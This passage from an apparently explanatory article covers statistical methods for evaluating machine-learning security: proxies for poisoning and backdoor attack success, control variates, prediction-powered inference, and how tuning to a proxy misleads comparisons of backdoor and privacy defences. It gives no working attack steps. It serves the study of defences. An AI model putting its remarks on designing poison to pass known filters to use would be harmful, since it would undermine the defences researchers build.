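Validation should also cover several model sizes and datasets. When Xu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test on a different type of image classifier, the measure still worked. One attack succeeded on 9% to 22% of attempts against the pictures predicted to be hardest to attack, and on every attempt against those predicted to be easiest. But the measure failed on TinyImageNet, which testing on CIFAR-10 alone would not have revealed.

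Small datasets can be equally misleading about defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. When they ran a selection of the defences themselves, NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with more classes, but severely damaged the model's normal accuracy on ImageNet. Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, where it cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. But against a subtle attack on CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to below 10%, so a team that used that test to choose a defence for ImageNet would have rejected the best one.

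Finally, before seeing the results, the team should decide how it will act on the proxy. Suppose the team in the invented example planned to accept a defence if no attack had a success rate above 50%. The proxy predicts success rates below 50% for all six attacks, so the defence passes, although three of them succeed more than 50% of the time in full runs. The team could use earlier full runs to set a lower cut-off for the proxy. If it chose the cut-off after seeing the new predictions, it could make almost any defence pass or fail.

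Kaur suggests basing the cut-off on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, a developer should release a model only when the odds that it is safe are at least 100 to 1. This makes the standard explicit, although people may disagree about the harms.

### Combining a few real attacks with many proxy values

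If a team can afford some real attacks, it does not have to choose between them and the proxy. Suppose it wants to know the average success rate of an attack over 1,000 targets. It computes the proxy for all 1,000, chooses 50 at random and carries out the real attack on those. By chance, the 50 may be harder to attack than the rest. If the proxy shows this, the team can correct for it:

estimate = Y₅₀ + β × (X₁₀₀₀ − X₅₀)

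Y₅₀ is the average result of the 50 real attacks, X₅₀ is the average proxy value for the same targets, X₁₀₀₀ is the average proxy value for all 1,000, and β is a weight. Statisticians call a proxy used this way a control variate. If the attack works on 40% of the 50 targets, and the average proxy value is 26% for those targets but 30% for all 1,000, then with β = 1 the estimate is 44%.

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, does much the same calculation in a different order. It starts with the proxy's average, 30%, and adds the average amount by which the proxy fell short in the sample, 14 percentage points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight on the proxy, even if the proxy is biased, so a bad proxy only makes the estimate less precise.

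With the best possible weight, n real attacks and N proxy values, the variance of the estimate is

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

Here σ² is the variance of the real results across targets, and ρ is their correlation with the proxy. The proxy accounts for a share ρ² of the variance, which the team can average over all N targets. The team has to estimate the rest from the n real attacks.

For 50 real attacks, 1,000 proxy values and a correlation of 0.8, this gives

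σ² × (0.36/50 + 0.64/1,000) = 0.00784 × σ²

Without the proxy, the variance of an average over n attacks is σ²/n, so the team would need about 128 real attacks (1/0.00784) for the same precision. If the true success rate were 40%, the standard error would fall from 6.9 percentage points with 50 attacks alone to 4.3 with the proxy. In practice the gain is slightly smaller, because the team must estimate the best weight from its data.

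The benefit shrinks quickly as the correlation weakens. With Xu and colleagues' correlation of −0.144 for the attack from *Witches' Brew*, 50 real attacks plus the proxy would be only as informative as 51 real attacks alone. With −0.511, their figure for Bullseye Polytope, the equivalent would be about 66. The sign doesn't matter because the formula squares the correlation. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a proxy is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software reports results only when there are at least 15 real measurements, because the method becomes unreliable with very small samples.

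The calculation assumes the team chose the 50 targets at random. If the team attacked the targets that looked easiest, the proxy's average error on those would not represent its error on the other 950. Discarding failed experiments can cause the same problem if they tend to involve particular kinds of target. The calculation also assumes the real results are independent, but the results of 50 attacks in one trained model are not.

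Three full runs are too few for this method to be reliable, which limits its use on large models. If each 13-billion-parameter model could hold only one backdoor, 15 real results would cost about $590,000 to $750,000 at the rental prices used earlier, and 50 would cost $2 million to $2.5 million. The method is more practical for fine-tuning attacks, smaller models, or experiments where each model can hold several targets.

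Researchers already use these methods to evaluate AI systems, usually to reduce human labelling. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) builds on prediction-powered inference, and Arawjo's software uses it to correct AI judges' scores with a small set of human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applies it to automatic measures of text quality. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to rankings of language models when earlier answers influence which models people compare next. A similar extension would be useful in security, where researchers often choose their next attack based on how the last one did. In the 2026 examples, the expensive measurement is a person's judgement. The same formulas apply when the measurement is a real attack, which costs far more.

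### What happens when people tune to the proxy?

A proxy may become less reliable once people start using it to design attacks and defences, even if nobody intends to cheat. If a team tries many designs and keeps the one with the best proxy score, part of that score will usually be luck. If the proxy and the real outcome follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, designs that score two standard deviations above the mean on the proxy will average only 1.6 above the mean on the real outcome.

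Deliberate tuning to a proxy can do more damage because it can change how the proxy relates to the outcome. A defender who knows which signal a test measures can hide that signal without fixing the underlying weakness, and an attacker can design poison that passes a known filter. The correlation that researchers measured on older designs then no longer applies.

In an example from privacy research, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested five defences against membership inference on CIFAR-10. It measured the share of training-set members an attack found while wrongly identifying at most 0.1% of non-members. One defence replaced the model's confidence scores with random ones but kept the ranking of the labels. The standard attack, which relies on confidence scores, found only 2.1% of members, while a simple attack that used only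 the predicted labels found almost three times as many.

The standard test also averaged over ordinary images, which hid the leakage from the most vulnerable ones. When Aerni and colleagues tested images chosen to be vulnerable under each defence, the share of members that the attack identified rose by a factor of between 2 and more than 50. One defence, which trained its final model only on synthetic images, had looked like one of the most private but was now the second worst, with 72% of the vulnerable members identified. The standard test therefore ranked the defences wrongly, even if the designers were not trying to beat it.

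Aerni and colleagues needed a proxy for the leakage of the most vulnerable image. To check it, they used 20,000 models trained with no defence to measure the leakage of each image separately. The attack identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time when it was a member, compared with about 4% for members in general. They closely matched the result for the most vulnerable image with only 64 models by measuring the attack on 500 deliberately mislabelled images.

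This proxy did not work for every defence. Some methods learn mainly from unlabelled images, so they hardly memorise incorrect labels. Aerni and colleagues tested these methods with unusual images from another dataset instead, and the attack found up to 65% of members. A proxy validated on undefended models therefore needs another check for each new kind of defence.

Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the backdoor defences they reviewed had been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Combining proxy values with real attacks does not make up for a missing adaptive test. If the real attacks are weak, even a precise estimate will only measure how well the defence resists weak attacks.

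To limit tuning, an independent group can keep part of the test secret, and researchers can use full runs to check the designs that score best on the proxy, where selection makes errors most likely. They should also keep a random sample of real attacks, because the best-scoring designs alone would give a distorted picture of the proxy's accuracy.

### Can a proxy be better than one full run?

Despite these problems, an imperfect proxy can still be more informative than a single full run. Suppose one attack works in 70% of training runs and another in 40%. If a team tries each once, there is a 42% chance that only the stronger attack works, a 12% chance that only the weaker one does, and a 46% chance of a tie. If the team breaks ties by guessing, it will choose the stronger attack 65% of the time. A proxy that ranks such pairs correctly 80% of the time would be better, and the team would need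 four full runs of each attack to match it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those eight runs would cost roughly $310,000 to $400,000.

It is hard to establish that the proxy is right 80% of the time, because this requires comparing it with full runs. A large group could do this once and publish the results, but they would apply only to similar models and attacks. Only a successful full run can show that the attack works on a full-size model.

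A team that can afford only one large run could therefore use a proxy to choose the most promising attack, then test that attack in the full run. If the attack works and a clean model does not show the same behaviour, the team has shown that the attack is possible at full scale. If the attack fails, the team won't know whether using the proxy led them to choose a weak attack or the seed was unlucky.
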